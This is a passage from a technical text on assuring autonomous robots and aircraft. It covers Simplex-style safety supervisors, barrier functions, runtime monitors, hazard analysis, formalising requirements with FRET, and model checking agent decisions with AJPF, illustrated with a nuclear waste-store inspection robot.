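The switch also needs a rule for handing control back. If the agent regains control the moment the robot is safe, it may drive straight at the container again, and the two controllers may alternate many times a minute. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) prevents this by keeping the simple controller in charge until it has had time to stabilise the system.

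### Other kinds of supervisor

Process and nuclear plants use a simpler kind of supervisor that doesn't examine the controller's commands. A safety instrumented function has a sensor, some logic and a valve or breaker, ideally all separate from the control system. If the pressure in a vessel exceeds a limit, for example, the function closes the feed valve regardless of what the control system is doing. IEC 61508 grades these functions from SIL 1 to SIL 4.

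The white paper *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends a similar separation for learned components at hazardous sites. A machine-learning classifier should not connect directly to the motors, and a more analysable "governor" should check its output first. The white paper recommends these checks in addition to verification before deployment.

In aviation, this approach is usually called run-time assurance. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), written mainly for drones, offers it as another way to meet safety requirements when a function cannot go through a process such as DO-178C. The function might be a machine-learning autopilot, or a component from the car industry with a long service history but no aviation paperwork.

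In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues describe the draft of this edition, in which an input manager checks incoming data, a safety monitor looks for misbehaviour, a switch changes controllers, and one or more recovery functions keep the aircraft safe. All these parts need the same assurance level as the function they guard, so a supervisor for the most critical functions must meet the strictest level. At every operating point in the agent's intended range, the applicant must have a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that works. If either is missing, the applicant must develop it or exclude that point. The remaining points define the operating conditions in the certified envelope.

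In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Some errors would wreck a real robot, so developers can add a shield, a supervisor that filters the learner's actions. They could instead penalise dangerous behaviour, but Hobbs and colleagues point out that penalties are hard to weight and do not guarantee safety in operation. Researchers have not settled how best to use a shield during training. A learner that never collides in training may come to depend on its shield and act dangerously without it.

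A control barrier function adjusts the agent's command gradually, whereas Simplex replaces it outright. The engineer chooses a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. If the state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, the supervisor allows only commands u that satisfy

**∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0**

The first term is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Well inside the safe set, α(h) is large, so h can decrease quickly. At the edge, α(h) is zero, so h cannot decrease and the system cannot leave the set. The supervisor selects the allowed command closest to the agent's proposed command.

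For a simplified robot that can change speed instantly, an engineer might set h = d − 0.2 and α(h) = h, where d is the distance to a container in metres. Since d shrinks at speed v, the inequality becomes v ≤ d − 0.2. The robot may approach at up to 1 m/s when it is 1.2 metres away and up to 0.5 m/s at 0.7 metres, and it must slow towards a standstill as the gap nears 0.2 metres. For real machines, it is hard to find a large safe set in which the motors and brakes can always deliver at least one allowed command.

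Hobbs and colleagues say that barrier functions remove the abrupt back-and-forth of a switch but require more computation. By contrast, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* lists chattering as a drawback of safety filters and favours Simplex for machines with limited computing power. The smoothness probably depends a good deal on the implementation. The Robotarium, a laboratory where outside users run their own code on a group of small robots, uses barrier functions to prevent collisions, and its staff treat the submitted code as a black box.

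Some requirements concern the order of events, which a limit on the current state cannot express. Runtime verification checks a running system against a formal property, often written in temporal logic, a language for stating what must always or eventually hold. A tool converts the property into a monitor that follows the system's events and gives one of three verdicts. The verdict is "true" if no later events could violate the property, "false" if no later events could satisfy it, and "undecided" otherwise.

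| Property | Verdict while the robot runs |
|---|---|
| The robot never touches a container | Undecided until it touches one, then false |
| The robot eventually reaches its charger | Undecided until it arrives, then true |
| After every low-battery warning, the robot eventually reaches its charger | Always undecided |
| After every low-battery warning, the robot reaches its charger within ten minutes | Undecided until it misses a deadline, then false |

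A supervisor cannot act on a property that stays undecided. For example, if the requirement is that a robot eventually reaches its charger, the monitor never reports a failure, even when the robot has sat in an aisle for a week with a flat battery, because it might still get there one day. Adding a deadline lets the monitor report a failure once the deadline passes. A monitor that checks for collisions reports a failure too late to prevent one, so engineers monitor a stricter property, such as a minimum distance.

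A monitor can also detect when the system is leaving its operational design domain. In the waste store, a light sensor and the laser scanner can check the lighting and the aisle width. Water on the floor is harder to detect, and unlisted conditions require other tools, such as detectors of unfamiliar inputs. For drones, Nagarajan and colleagues give altitude, speed, area and flight time as examples of limits a supervisor can enforce. The monitor should act before the system crosses the boundary because the recovery function may depend on the same conditions, as a camera-guided return to base depends on lighting.

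### Evidence from aircraft and a robotic arm

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, in service on the F-16 fighter since autumn 2014, supervises a human pilot. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft dropped from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The system rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

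The system repeatedly predicts the path its recovery manoeuvre would take, and it takes over when that path comes within a buffer distance of the terrain. Its designers ranked its priorities as "do no harm", then "do not interfere", then "prevent collisions". It therefore does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speeds, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed, and the pilot can turn it off. In all these situations, safety depends on the pilot alone. The Arizona rescue shows that the mechanism works in a real emergency, but one rescue is too little evidence to estimate how often it would fail.

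In 2022 and 2023, machine-learning agents flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, with safety pilots aboard who could take control. ASTM's standard also allows for a human to act as the recovery function. But a trained pilot can handle far more situations than a short verified program can, so flights with a backup pilot are only weak evidence that a software supervisor would work.

Farrell and colleagues wrote 20 formal requirements for an existing robotic arm system for capturing space debris, covering areas such as the choice of grasping point, collision avoidance and the force applied. They checked the system with a proof tool before operation and with monitors during operation. The monitors could detect faults that the researchers injected. This is encouraging, though researchers who plant a fault already know what kind of failure to look for. Some requirements appeared to hold in simulation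 but ran into the limits of the physical hardware.

### Whether a regulator can disregard the agent

Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) makes the strong claim that, although a learned component may still behave unexpectedly, the architecture ensures that this has no impact on safety. If so, a regulator could approve the supervisor and disregard the agent. Some existing practice is similar. Sha describes a flight guidance system certified to Level C that steers an autopilot certified to Level A. ASTM's standard allows upgrades to the complex function after certification and aims to keep later changes to the approval small.

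A supervisor may fail along with the agent if the two share parts. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only if the simple controller and the switch run correctly, and that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the agent and the supervisor share a processor, a runaway agent program can delay the braking command. If they share a scanner that misses a ladder, neither will stop for it. Sha responds that engineers must also verify that the agent cannot corrupt the supervisor and that the supervisor always runs on time. His collaborators planned to put the simple controller on a separate chip, where operating system faults could not affect it. Sensors are harder to separate, because a second scanner of the same type may miss the same ladder. A contact switch on the bumper would detect the ladder, but only on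 impact.

Needless interventions are a practical problem. While the F-16 system was in development, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off. If a supervisor checks the waste-store robot ten times a second, it makes 288,000 checks in an eight-hour shift. At a hypothetical rate of one false alarm per 100,000 checks, it would stop the robot about three times a shift. Defenders of supervisors reply that designers can measure when an intervention becomes unwelcome. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Engineers concluded from the results that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. But starting that late leaves little room for errors in the terrain map or the predicted path.

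Stopping a system may itself be dangerous. A robot might stop in an aisle that a rescuer needs, an aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, and a nuclear reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian as it tried to pull over after a collision. Defenders can reply that the theory already requires the simple controller that takes over to reach a state in which the system can safely remain, such as a holding circle for an aeroplane or a safe orbit for a spacecraft.

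A supervisor can also have several recovery manoeuvres, but they may conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular design that handles the most critical danger first, so an aircraft avoiding the ground might stray into forbidden airspace. An integrated design can account for both dangers together, but it takes longer to build and costs more. Each added manoeuvre also complicates a controller that is meant to be simple. For example, a car that has to find a safe place to pull over needs almost as much perception as one that drives normally.

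A supervisor enforces only the limits that someone has specified. It will keep an inspection robot from touching a container, but it won't make the robot report a dripping pipe unless a requirement covers leaks. Defenders can answer that every verification method has this gap, and that a limit on the whole machine's behaviour, such as a minimum distance from containers, works even against causes nobody foresaw. This answer is good for harmful actions but weaker for omissions. A robot that never inspects one row can still stay within the distance limit, and a supervisor that can only stop the robot cannot do the inspection for it.

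Even with a complete specification, the accident rate depends on how often the supervisor has to intervene. The emergency stop in the SIL example fails once in 500 demands, which limited collisions to one in 5,000 years only because the stop was needed once in ten years. If an update made the agent head for a container once a month, the same emergency stop, with the same certificate, would allow a collision about once in 42 years.

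Hobbs and colleagues say that run-time assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller. They also advise against adding a supervisor where a simple controller could do the whole job, because the extra parts cost money and can fail. If a robot needs a complex agent, the regulator can leave much of the agent's internal working unexamined, but someone has to establish how often the supervisor will need to act. Operators can count interventions once the robot is in service, but before approval the applicant has to estimate the number, which requires evidence about the agent itself.

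## Turning hazards and human rules into checkable requirements

Evidence about an agent has to show that it meets some requirement, but rules written for people leave professional behaviour unstated, such as a human inspector reporting a dripping pipe. Fisher and colleagues give the example of an airline pilot, who knows that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts. They add that no rule requires a pilot to keep checking that the aircraft has both wings, because a pilot would notice if one came off. Software might detect only the resulting instability and keep choosing manoeuvres that need two wings.

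An applicant has to state the missing parts precisely enough for a program to check them. Engineers usually start from what could go wrong.

### From a hazard to a written requirement

A hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm. In one method, SHARD, analysts go through a model of the system function by function and apply five guide words to each. For the waste-store robot's function "stop 50 cm from a container", they might write:

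| Guide word | What could happen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The robot does not stop | It strikes the container |
| Commission | The robot stops with no container nearby | It blocks the aisle and misses its row |
| Early | The robot stops two metres away | The photographs are too coarse to show rust |
| Late | The robot stops after passing the 50 cm mark | It may touch the container |
| Value | The robot stops at the wrong place because its map is 20 cm out | It may touch the container |

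Each row leads to at least one requirement, such as a minimum distance, a limit on needless stops or a limit on map errors. But the guide words apply only to functions in the model. If the model doesn't include looking for leaks as one of the robot's functions, the analysts can't test that function for omission, and they will miss a dripping pipe.

Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, rewrote 146 requirements for a dressing-assistance robot so that a computer could check them. The requirements came from a SHARD analysis of the robot and from a separate analysis of mistakes by the user, such as moving into the robot's path. Many contained vague words like "timely". A specialist who had run dressing experiments in the laboratory supplied figures from experience, so "timely" became five time steps in one requirement and 30 seconds in another. For detecting possible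 collisions, "a high level of accuracy" became a probability of at least 0.9. The original phrase was too vague to dispute, but a reader can object to 0.9 because it would let the robot miss one possible collision in ten.

The researchers also had to split some requirements and merge others. One recommendation from the hazard analysis, for a user who obstructs the robot's path, was to track the user, give a warning at a boundary "and/or" provide an emergency stop. They split this into three requirements, one of which matched a requirement from another stage of dressing. The 146 original requirements became 117 distinct ones. The work took ten weeks, including about ten hours of discussion with the specialist.

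### From a sentence to temporal logic

Chakraborty and colleagues used FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, a free program from NASA. An engineer writes each requirement in a restricted form of English called FRETISH, and FRET translates it into temporal logic. A sentence has up to seven fields in a fixed order:

| Field | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The operating mode in which the requirement applies | in inspection mode |
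| Condition | What triggers the requirement | upon battery_low |
| Component (compulsory) | The part of the system responsible | Robot |
| "Shall" (compulsory) | The word that marks a requirement | shall |
| Probability | How likely the system must be to comply | with probability ≥ 0.99 |
| Timing | When the response must hold | within 600 seconds |
| Response (compulsory) | What must be true | satisfy at_charger |

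A single word can change what a requirement means. According to *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025), "upon" triggers the response at the moment a condition becomes true, while "whenever" triggers it at every moment the condition is true. If a robot must "immediately" head for its charger *upon* a low battery, it can comply by heading there for one time step and then going back to work. With *whenever*, it must keep heading for the charger as long as the battery is low.

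The two basic operators of temporal logic are "always", written G, and "eventually", written F. The robot's minimum distance from the containers is an "always" requirement:

```
FRETISH:  Robot shall always satisfy clearance >= 0.5
Logic:    G (clearance >= 0.5)
```

If the engineer forgets the word "always", FRET still accepts the sentence. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) notes that FRET assumes "eventually" when the timing field is empty. The formula becomes F (clearance >= 0.5), which the robot satisfies if it is at least half a metre from every container once, perhaps while on its charger before it sets off, even if it later hits one.

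The variable "clearance" also leaves some decisions unstated. It has to mean the distance to the nearest container, because FRETISH has no way to write "for every container". Farrell and colleagues met this limit with an inspection rover, for which 7 of the 28 requirements needed stand-in variables. Somebody must also decide whether to measure from the scanner or from the edge of the robot, two distances that could differ by 20 cm.

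Now suppose that a forklift may push a container towards the robot. No robot can then guarantee 50 cm at every moment, so the engineers add a requirement to move away, with a deadline:

```
FRETISH:  Upon too_close Robot shall within 5 seconds satisfy clear
Logic:    G ((not too_close and X too_close) -> X F[0,5] clear)
          and (too_close -> F[0,5] clear)
```

Here "too_close" means a clearance under 0.5 metres, "clear" means 0.5 or more, X means "at the next step" and the arrow means "if … then". The formula follows the pattern Chakraborty and colleagues give for their 30-second requirement. The first line covers every moment when the robot becomes too close, and the second covers a robot that starts too close. F[0,5] means "at some point from now up to 5". The 5 has no unit, so the engineers must separately state how long a step lasts.

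Without the deadline, F[0,5] would be a plain F, and no monitor could report a violation, as with the robot that must "eventually" reach its charger. The version with a deadline is still looser than the original "always" requirement, because it allows five seconds at any distance, including contact. The engineers would therefore also keep a strict rule, perhaps that the robot itself must never drive to within 50 cm of a container.

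Most of the dressing robot's 117 requirements specified either an immediate reaction or the order of events. Of these, 44 used "immediately" and 38 used "before", as in checking a garment before confirming that the robot has found it. "Immediately" means within the same step of the model, so it does not establish that a real arm stops without delay.

### Three road-junction rules

Hazard analysis produces new requirements, but many jobs already have rules that the public and the courts recognise. *A Double-Level Model Checking Approach for an Agent-Based Autonomous Vehicle* (Alves, Dennis and Fisher, 2021) tried to express some of these in logic. The UK Highway Code has 14 rules on road junctions, numbered 170 to 183, and the paper modelled the first three. Under Rule 170, drivers should watch for other road users, give way to pedestrians who have started to cross, and wait for a safe gap.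 Rule 171 requires them to stop behind the line at a stop sign and then wait for a safe gap. Where there are broken white lines, Rule 172 requires them to give way to traffic on the main road.

All three were translated in some form. The parts about signs, lines and stopping were the easiest because they involve yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a car is behind the line. *Mind the Gaps*, a 2025 attempt at the same set of rules, used Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can run. It translates rule 171 into a stop at the line followed by a query about whether the car has permission to enter.

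"Safe gap" was hard to turn into a checkable requirement because no single distance suits every situation. Suppose a car needs four seconds to clear a junction. An approaching vehicle covers about 54 metres in that time at 30 mph and about 107 metres at 60 mph. A driver also allows for rain, a lorry that cannot brake quickly and the possibility that the other vehicle will speed up. An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Formalisation and Implementation of Road Junction Rules on an Autonomous Vehicle*, used "safe gap" as a general symbol for any situation that calls for extra care. In the 2021 program, the simulated environment randomly sets whether a safe gap exists and passes the result to the agent.

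Alves and colleagues confirmed 30 properties of their models, including that the agent enters only when it believes there is a safe gap and no road user in the way. This shows that the agent applies the rule correctly to the information it receives. The result does not cover judging the gap, which is the hard part of the rule for a learner driver. The researchers also left out speed, steering and collision avoidance.

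They also had to invent time limits, because the Highway Code does not specify how long to look for pedestrians. They allowed up to three time units for looking and between one and five for waiting, and describe these limits as assumptions that a human reader would supply without noticing. Space raises a similar difficulty. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) observes that the few earlier formalisations captured only the order of events, and adds a logic for where vehicles are.

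Translating the rules into formulas removed the Highway Code's distinction between legal requirements, marked "MUST", and advice, marked "should". Rule 170 mostly gives advice and rule 171 states a legal duty, but both became "always" formulas with equal force.

### Requirements from the way people are licensed

When software takes over a job that requires a licence, Fisher and colleagues propose deriving requirements from what the licensing process assesses and what it takes for granted. They divide the work into four areas.

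The first area is licensing. An examiner checks physical skill, knowledge of the field, knowledge of the regulations and a sense of which rules matter most. Simulation can test software's skills, and scenarios or formal proofs can test whether it applies the knowledge. The second area is the human capabilities that no examiner tests, such as feeling an unusual vibration, recognising an alarming noise on first hearing it, and wanting to stay alive. The third is the relevant law and the situations that justify departing from it. The fourth is the interface. A cockpit is designed for an operator with hands, a limited reaction speed and enough common sense to interpret its warnings. After one engine explosion, a crew faced many seemingly unrelated alerts, but the pilot worked out what had happened and landed safely.

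Fisher and colleagues recognise that copying the licence exam for software would be a mistake. A written exam works for people because they cannot memorise every answer, so a high mark suggests that they can reason about the subject. Software can store every answer without being able to use any of them. For example, the waste-store robot could return "50 cm" to a question about clearance and still drive into a container.

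Practical tests have a related weakness. A driving examiner sees perhaps forty minutes of driving and infers the rest, because people who handle a roundabout and a hill start competently tend to handle other situations competently too. Nobody has established that this is true of software. An agent that passes forty scenarios may fail another that a person would find easier than any of them.

The method should still catch requirements that hazard analysis misses, because it starts from the job instead of the machine's functions. Reviewing how a site trains its inspectors, for example, might well reveal the duty to report leaks. The method can also shorten the list of requirements. An autopilot used only at cruising altitude does not need a pilot's landing skills, and software does not need to be checked for aggression or wounded pride. The second area is the weak point, since it depends on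 people noticing what they take for granted. Fisher and colleagues provide good prompts for this, but no way to tell when the list is complete. Many jobs also have no licence to start from.

### Requirements to get the work done

A robot in the waste store can satisfy every distance rule by never leaving its charger. Similarly, Fisher and colleagues note that an air traffic control system could prevent all conflicts by grounding every aircraft. They propose that regulators also specify how busy the system must be, such as how many aircraft the airspace has to handle and how long a flight may wait for clearance in safe conditions. These requirements matter particularly for software that learns, because doing nothing may be the easiest way for it to avoid a penalty.

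The engineers might require the robot to inspect a row within two hours of a request. If both aisles are blocked, it cannot do that without hitting something, so they allow it to report the row as unreachable instead. But a robot could then meet the requirement by sitting on its charger and reporting every row as unreachable. The engineers therefore have to allow that report only when both aisles are in fact blocked, and add a requirement for how the robot detects that they are.

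### Conflicts between rules and reasons to break them

FRET can look for conflicts between requirements using a realisability check, which tests whether any program could satisfy them all. Chakraborty and colleagues found such a conflict in the dressing robot's requirements for unclear commands. One required the robot to confirm a command immediately whenever there was ambiguity or risk, and another required it to use several kinds of input before confirming whenever the spoken command was incomplete. An incomplete, ambiguous command triggers both, and the robot cannot confirm immediately if it must gather more input first.

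They proposed a new wording but do not report whether it removed every conflict. In most of the categories they checked, the tool also found that the requirements did not fully specify the robot's starting state. Some checks ran out of time, and the method ignores probabilities. Finding no conflicts would therefore have limited value, but a reported conflict is useful because engineers can read the sentences involved.

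Sometimes a rule should give way. Suppose a failing drone can either come down in a populated area or cross a forbidden boundary around empty land. Fisher and colleagues say it should tell air traffic control and cross the boundary. A requirement to "always" stay outside the boundary would prohibit this, but the drone could crash in the populated area and still comply.

One remedy is to write the exception into the requirement. For the robot that has to squeeze past a stack of containers to let a rescuer through, the engineers could write:

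```
Whenever not rescue Robot shall immediately satisfy clearance >= 0.5
Robot shall always satisfy clearance >= 0.3
```

A rescue now overrides the first distance but never the second. The safety of this exception depends on what sets "rescue" to true. A switch in the control room is easy to defend, but a neural network could again mistake a pile of overalls for a collapsed worker.

Listed exceptions cover only the emergencies that someone foresaw. Designers can instead rank the rules, as in the principles layer, or score outcomes by severity. A falling drone might then land on a pile of rubbish rather than the parked car beside it because the repair bill would be lower, with harm to a person rated worse than any damage to property. A ranking can handle a situation that nobody listed, but it is harder to check. To show that the drone was right to break a rule, an assessor must list the options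 it had at that moment and show that none of them broke only less important rules.

### Who writes the rules and who checks the translation

Fisher and colleagues ask regulators for rules that cover a system's decisions as well as its hardware, perhaps in separate standards for software. Regulators would list the regulations that the system must obey, the overall behaviour they expect and the things that must never happen, including those too obvious to write down for people. Fisher and colleagues give the example of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Such a machine must never deliver radiation unless hospital staff have activated it. Regulators would also have to say which rules are absolute and rank the others.

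Vague terms are harder to deal with. A 2019 Law Commission summary of consultation responses, quoted by Alves and colleagues, says that nobody can predict every future driving scenario and that it is unrealistic to ask developers to prescribe behaviour for each one. It proposes a forum to interpret phrases such as "safe gap". This seems sensible, because at present whoever writes the formula chooses the number. A regulator who cannot publish a figure for every road could at least require applicants to disclose and justify theirs. Rewriting the rules would also expose duplication. Alves and colleagues found that rules 175 and 176, both on traffic lights, overlap, and suggested combining them.

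Checking that a formula means what the original rule meant takes knowledge of both the job and logic, and few people have both. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore had two experts review every requirement, one who knew the job and one who knew logic. FRET helps the job expert by displaying a diagram of each requirement, and *A Methodology for Developing a Verifiable Aircraft Engine Controller from Formal Requirements* (2021) recommends these diagrams for sanity checks. Meaning can still get lost. Two of the dressing robot's requirements, to listen for the user while it is speaking and to stop speaking when the user speaks, ended up as the same formula, which covers only the requirement to stop.

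A slip in the logic is just as easy to miss. With its names simplified, the formula that Alves and colleagues print for rule 172 is:

```
G ((on_road and entering_junction)
   and ((broken_lines or give_way_sign) -> give_way))
```

They explain in English that the rule applies "when" the car is entering the junction, but their formula uses "and". Read literally, the formula requires the car to be entering a junction at every moment. The error did not invalidate their results, because they checked 30 separately written properties and not this formula. A traffic lawyer with no training in logic could have helped to find it. Someone would only have had to apply the formula to a few everyday scenes and show her the results, because it would have classed a legally parked car as breaking rule 172.

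## Proving properties of the agent's decisions

Once engineers have written a requirement in temporal logic, they can check whether the agent's program satisfies it, usually by model checking, an automatic search through every reachable state of a program or model for a violation. A completed search covers every situation in the model, whereas fifty tests of the waste-store robot give evidence about only fifty. The method suits the decision layer because its plans depend on a few yes-or-no beliefs.

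In 1997, two years before the Remote Agent controlled the Deep Space 1 probe, Klaus Havelund and colleagues at NASA translated part of the agent's executive into the input language of the model checker SPIN. They found five faults in how concurrent tasks interacted. In one, a task checked for changes, found none and went to sleep until the next signal. If a change came between the check and the sleep, which seldom happens in ordinary testing, the task missed its signal and could sleep forever.

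The fault that later stalled the executive in flight was of the same kind, but it was in a neighbouring part of the software that the researchers had not analysed. Their search had worked on the code it covered, but it gave no assurance about the rest.

The translation also took a lot of manual work, and a mistranslated program can pass a check that the original would fail. Partly because of this experience, NASA developed Java Pathfinder, a tool for checking Java programs. Its later versions search the program itself rather than a translation of it.

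### Running the agent through every case

Agent Java Pathfinder (AJPF) extends NASA's Java Pathfinder to BDI agents. It is part of a free package of agent software documented in *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024* (Dennis, 2024). The interpreter for Gwendolen, the package's main agent language, is a Java program, so AJPF can check the same plans that will later run on the robot.

The robot's surroundings are harder to include because they exist outside the Java program. Engineers first read the agent's program and list every belief that can come from the sensors and every message that can affect the agent's behaviour. For the waste-store robot, the list might contain "battery low", "main aisle blocked" and "far aisle blocked". They then write a verification environment, a small substitute for the world that gives the agent a new random selection from the list each time it acts.

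AJPF runs the agent in a modified Java virtual machine (the software that executes Java programs) that can return to an earlier point in a run. When the environment makes a random choice, AJPF takes one option and continues until the run ends or reaches a state it has already visited. It then goes back to the latest choice with an untried option and takes that one. If a run violates the property, AJPF reports it as a counterexample, which engineers can replay to see what went wrong.

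AJPF's properties can refer to the agent's reasons as well as its actions:

| Expression | Meaning |
|---|---|
| B(robot, battery_low) | The robot believes that its battery is low |
| G(robot, at_charger) | The robot has the goal of being at its charger |
| I(robot, at_charger) | The robot has an intention to reach its charger |
| ItD(robot, stop) | The robot intends to carry out the action "stop" |
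| D(robot, stop) | The last action to change the surroundings was the robot's "stop" |
| P(battery_low) | "Battery low" is among the facts that the environment currently supplies |

Engineers combine these expressions with "always", typed as [], and "eventually", typed as <>.

Dennis uses two cars on a motorway to explain why the environment has to branch. Each car's agent accelerates until it learns that it has reached the speed limit, then holds its speed. If the simulated road raises each car's speed by one unit at each step and reports the limit at five, and the cars take turns in a fixed order, the model has only one possible run, so checking it amounts to a single test. A random environment can report the limit immediately, much later or never.

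### How the states multiply

The robot's three beliefs have eight combinations, and any of them can occur after each action. Two actions therefore allow 64 sequences of beliefs, and ten allow more than a billion (8¹⁰). AJPF does not have to follow each sequence separately, because many lead to the same state. The five plans in the robot's library contain 13 steps, and an idle robot adds one more position. With one plan running at a time, for one row, there are at most 14 × 8 = 112 states.

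Each extra belief from the sensors doubles that number, and the agent's memory can increase it much more. If the robot remembers which of 20 rows it has inspected, every state splits into as many as 2²⁰ versions, about a million, and the total can reach roughly 117 million. Using several agents multiplies the possibilities again because they may act in different orders. Two agents that each take three actions can interleave them in 20 ways.

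Sample runs in Dennis's manual show how long AJPF takes to check a program. A program in which two agents put down a block and a flag had 31 states and took five seconds. A search-and-rescue team, with one agent to lift rubble and another to treat the injured, had 2,055 states and took 14 seconds. The second run executed about 117 million Java instructions, or 57,000 for each new state, because AJPF has to run the agent language's interpreter as well as the agent. At the same rate, the waste-store robot with a memory of 20 rows would take about nine days, if the computer had enough memory. Its engineers would do better to check one row at a time and argue separately that the rows do not affect one another.

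### Assumptions about the world

A completely random environment makes very few assumptions about the world, but many reasonable properties fail in it. Suppose the engineers want a robot with a low battery to get back to its charger:

```
[] (B(robot, battery_low) -> <> B(robot, at_charger))
```

AJPF will reject this property even for a good set of plans, because in some runs the robot drives along a clear aisle and the environment never reports that it has arrived. The engineers can exclude these runs by adding the assumption that a robot driving down a clear aisle eventually believes it has reached the end.

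With that assumption, AJPF would find the fault in plan 5, which sends a robot with a low battery down the main aisle even when the aisle is blocked. If the engineers had chosen an easier property, such as "a robot with a low battery eventually sets off for its charger", the faulty library would have passed.

AJPF's developers had a similar difficulty with a satellite agent. They could not prove that the satellite always stays on its path, because a leaking fuel line can push it off. They could prove that once the agent notices it has left the path, it forms an intention to return. Some of their failed attempts to prove stronger properties also produced useful counterexamples. In one, the satellite received a request to move elsewhere while it was still correcting its course, and its goals could then interact so that it tried to go to two places at once.

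Every assumption removes runs from the search, and a false one may remove the run that causes an accident. Engineers need other evidence that each assumption holds, such as a proof about the control layer or a set of driving tests. They can also use a monitor to detect violations while the robot is working.

AJPF also treats an extremely unlikely run the same as a common one. Dennis gives the example of a robot that searches a grid of nine squares for a person who keeps moving between three of them. "The robot eventually finds the person" is false in ordinary temporal logic, because the two could miss each other forever. AJPF can export its model to Prism, a model checker that handles probabilities. Prism calculates that the robot finds the person with probability 1 and has about a 35 per cent chance of ever checking the last square. These results depend on the programmer's probabilities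 for where the person goes (50, 30 and 20 per cent).

Matt Webster and colleagues applied AJPF to an agent that flies an unmanned aircraft. They chose three rules that human pilots follow. Two aircraft meeting head-on must both turn right, an aircraft near an aerodrome must make its turns to the left unless told otherwise, and an aircraft may not taxi without permission. Their simulated environment included a sensor unit, a navigation manager and an air traffic controller.

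The agent satisfied all three rules in their translated forms. For example, whenever it believed that an object was approaching head-on, it believed that its own direction was to the right. Translating the rules can also reveal conflicts between them. An aircraft that meets another head-on near an aerodrome would have to turn both right and left, so the formula for aerodromes covers only turns that are part of normal navigation. However, three rules are a very small part of what a pilot has to know, and the proof depends on the sensor unit reporting the other aircraft.

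### Safe-ROS, a verified supervisor for an inspection robot

Model checking can also cover a safety supervisor. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, built one for a four-wheeled robot that inspects a nuclear store. The robot's navigation runs on ROS, the Robot Operating System, a widely used set of software for connecting robot components. Many ROS packages have no formal verification, and the navigation relies on probabilistic estimates of where the robot is. Benjumea and colleagues left this software unverified and added a Gwendolen agent to watch over it. The agent has a single plan:

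```
+too_close : {True} <- stop_moving, +stopped;
```

When the agent gains the belief that it is too close to an obstacle, it sends a stop command and adds the belief that it has stopped. "{True}" means the plan has no further condition.

The plan comes from a requirement to keep a safe distance from obstacles. Benjumea and colleagues made this more precise: when the robot detects an obstacle within 5 cm, it must stop immediately. They used FRET to turn the requirement into temporal logic, then rewrote it in terms of beliefs for AJPF:

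```
[] (B(agilex_agent, too_close) -> <> B(agilex_agent, stopped))
```

Whenever the agent believes it is too close, it eventually believes it has stopped. AJPF confirmed this property.

The supervisor also needs a way to overrule the navigation software. A small program called an interceptor sits between the navigation software and the wheels. Normally it passes on each speed command unchanged, but after a stop request it sends a speed of zero instead. Benjumea and colleagues wrote the interceptor in Python and then modelled its logic in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof system. In Dafny, the programmer states what each piece of code must achieve, and the system tries to prove that it does so for every possible input. It proved three such obligations automatically:

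| Part of the interceptor | What Dafny proved |
|---|---|
| Start-up | No stop request is active at the start |
| Receiving a message from the supervisor | The stop request becomes active if the message is "true" and inactive if it is "false" |
| Receiving a speed command | The output is zero while a stop request is active, and otherwise equals the command |

AJPF tries the cases one at a time. Dafny instead translates the code and the obligations into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic theorem prover, so the result covers every speed command, however many there are.

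The researchers also tested the whole system in a simulated waste store, sending the robot to three inspection points and back. The supervisor stopped the robot so often that they had to adjust the navigation settings to keep its routes out of unsafe areas, and even then the supervisor intervened several times. They take this as evidence that the supervisor is effective and necessary. It also suggests that the navigation software relied heavily on the supervisor to keep the robot safe.

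In the laboratory, Benjumea and colleagues moved cones and barrels away from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the threshold. They do not report the number of runs, the robot's speed or how far from the obstacle it stopped. The tests therefore show that the parts work together, but they are not enough to estimate how often the supervisor would fail.

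### What the proof leaves out

The original requirement was that the robot stop "immediately", but AJPF cannot express deadlines, so the property it checked requires only that the robot stop "eventually". A robot that stops ten minutes after striking a container would satisfy this property.

Whether 5 cm is enough depends on the robot's speed. With the figures used earlier for the waste-store robot (a delay of 0.1 seconds and a braking deceleration of 1 m/s²), the stopping-distance formula gives a maximum safe speed of about 0.23 m/s. At 0.5 m/s, the robot would cover the 5 cm before its brakes took effect, so it would hit the obstacle at full speed. The real delay might well be longer, because a scanner reading has to reach the Java program over a network link before the stop command can travel back to the interceptor.

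The comparison with 5 cm is in the Java code that turns scanner readings into beliefs, not in the verified agent, and the verification environment replaces that code during the search. If a programmer had typed 5 mm by mistake, AJPF would have returned the same result. The published excerpt also compares 5 cm with the scanner's smallest reading. A scanner measures from its own position, so unless other code corrects for this, the gap at the robot's edge could be much smaller.

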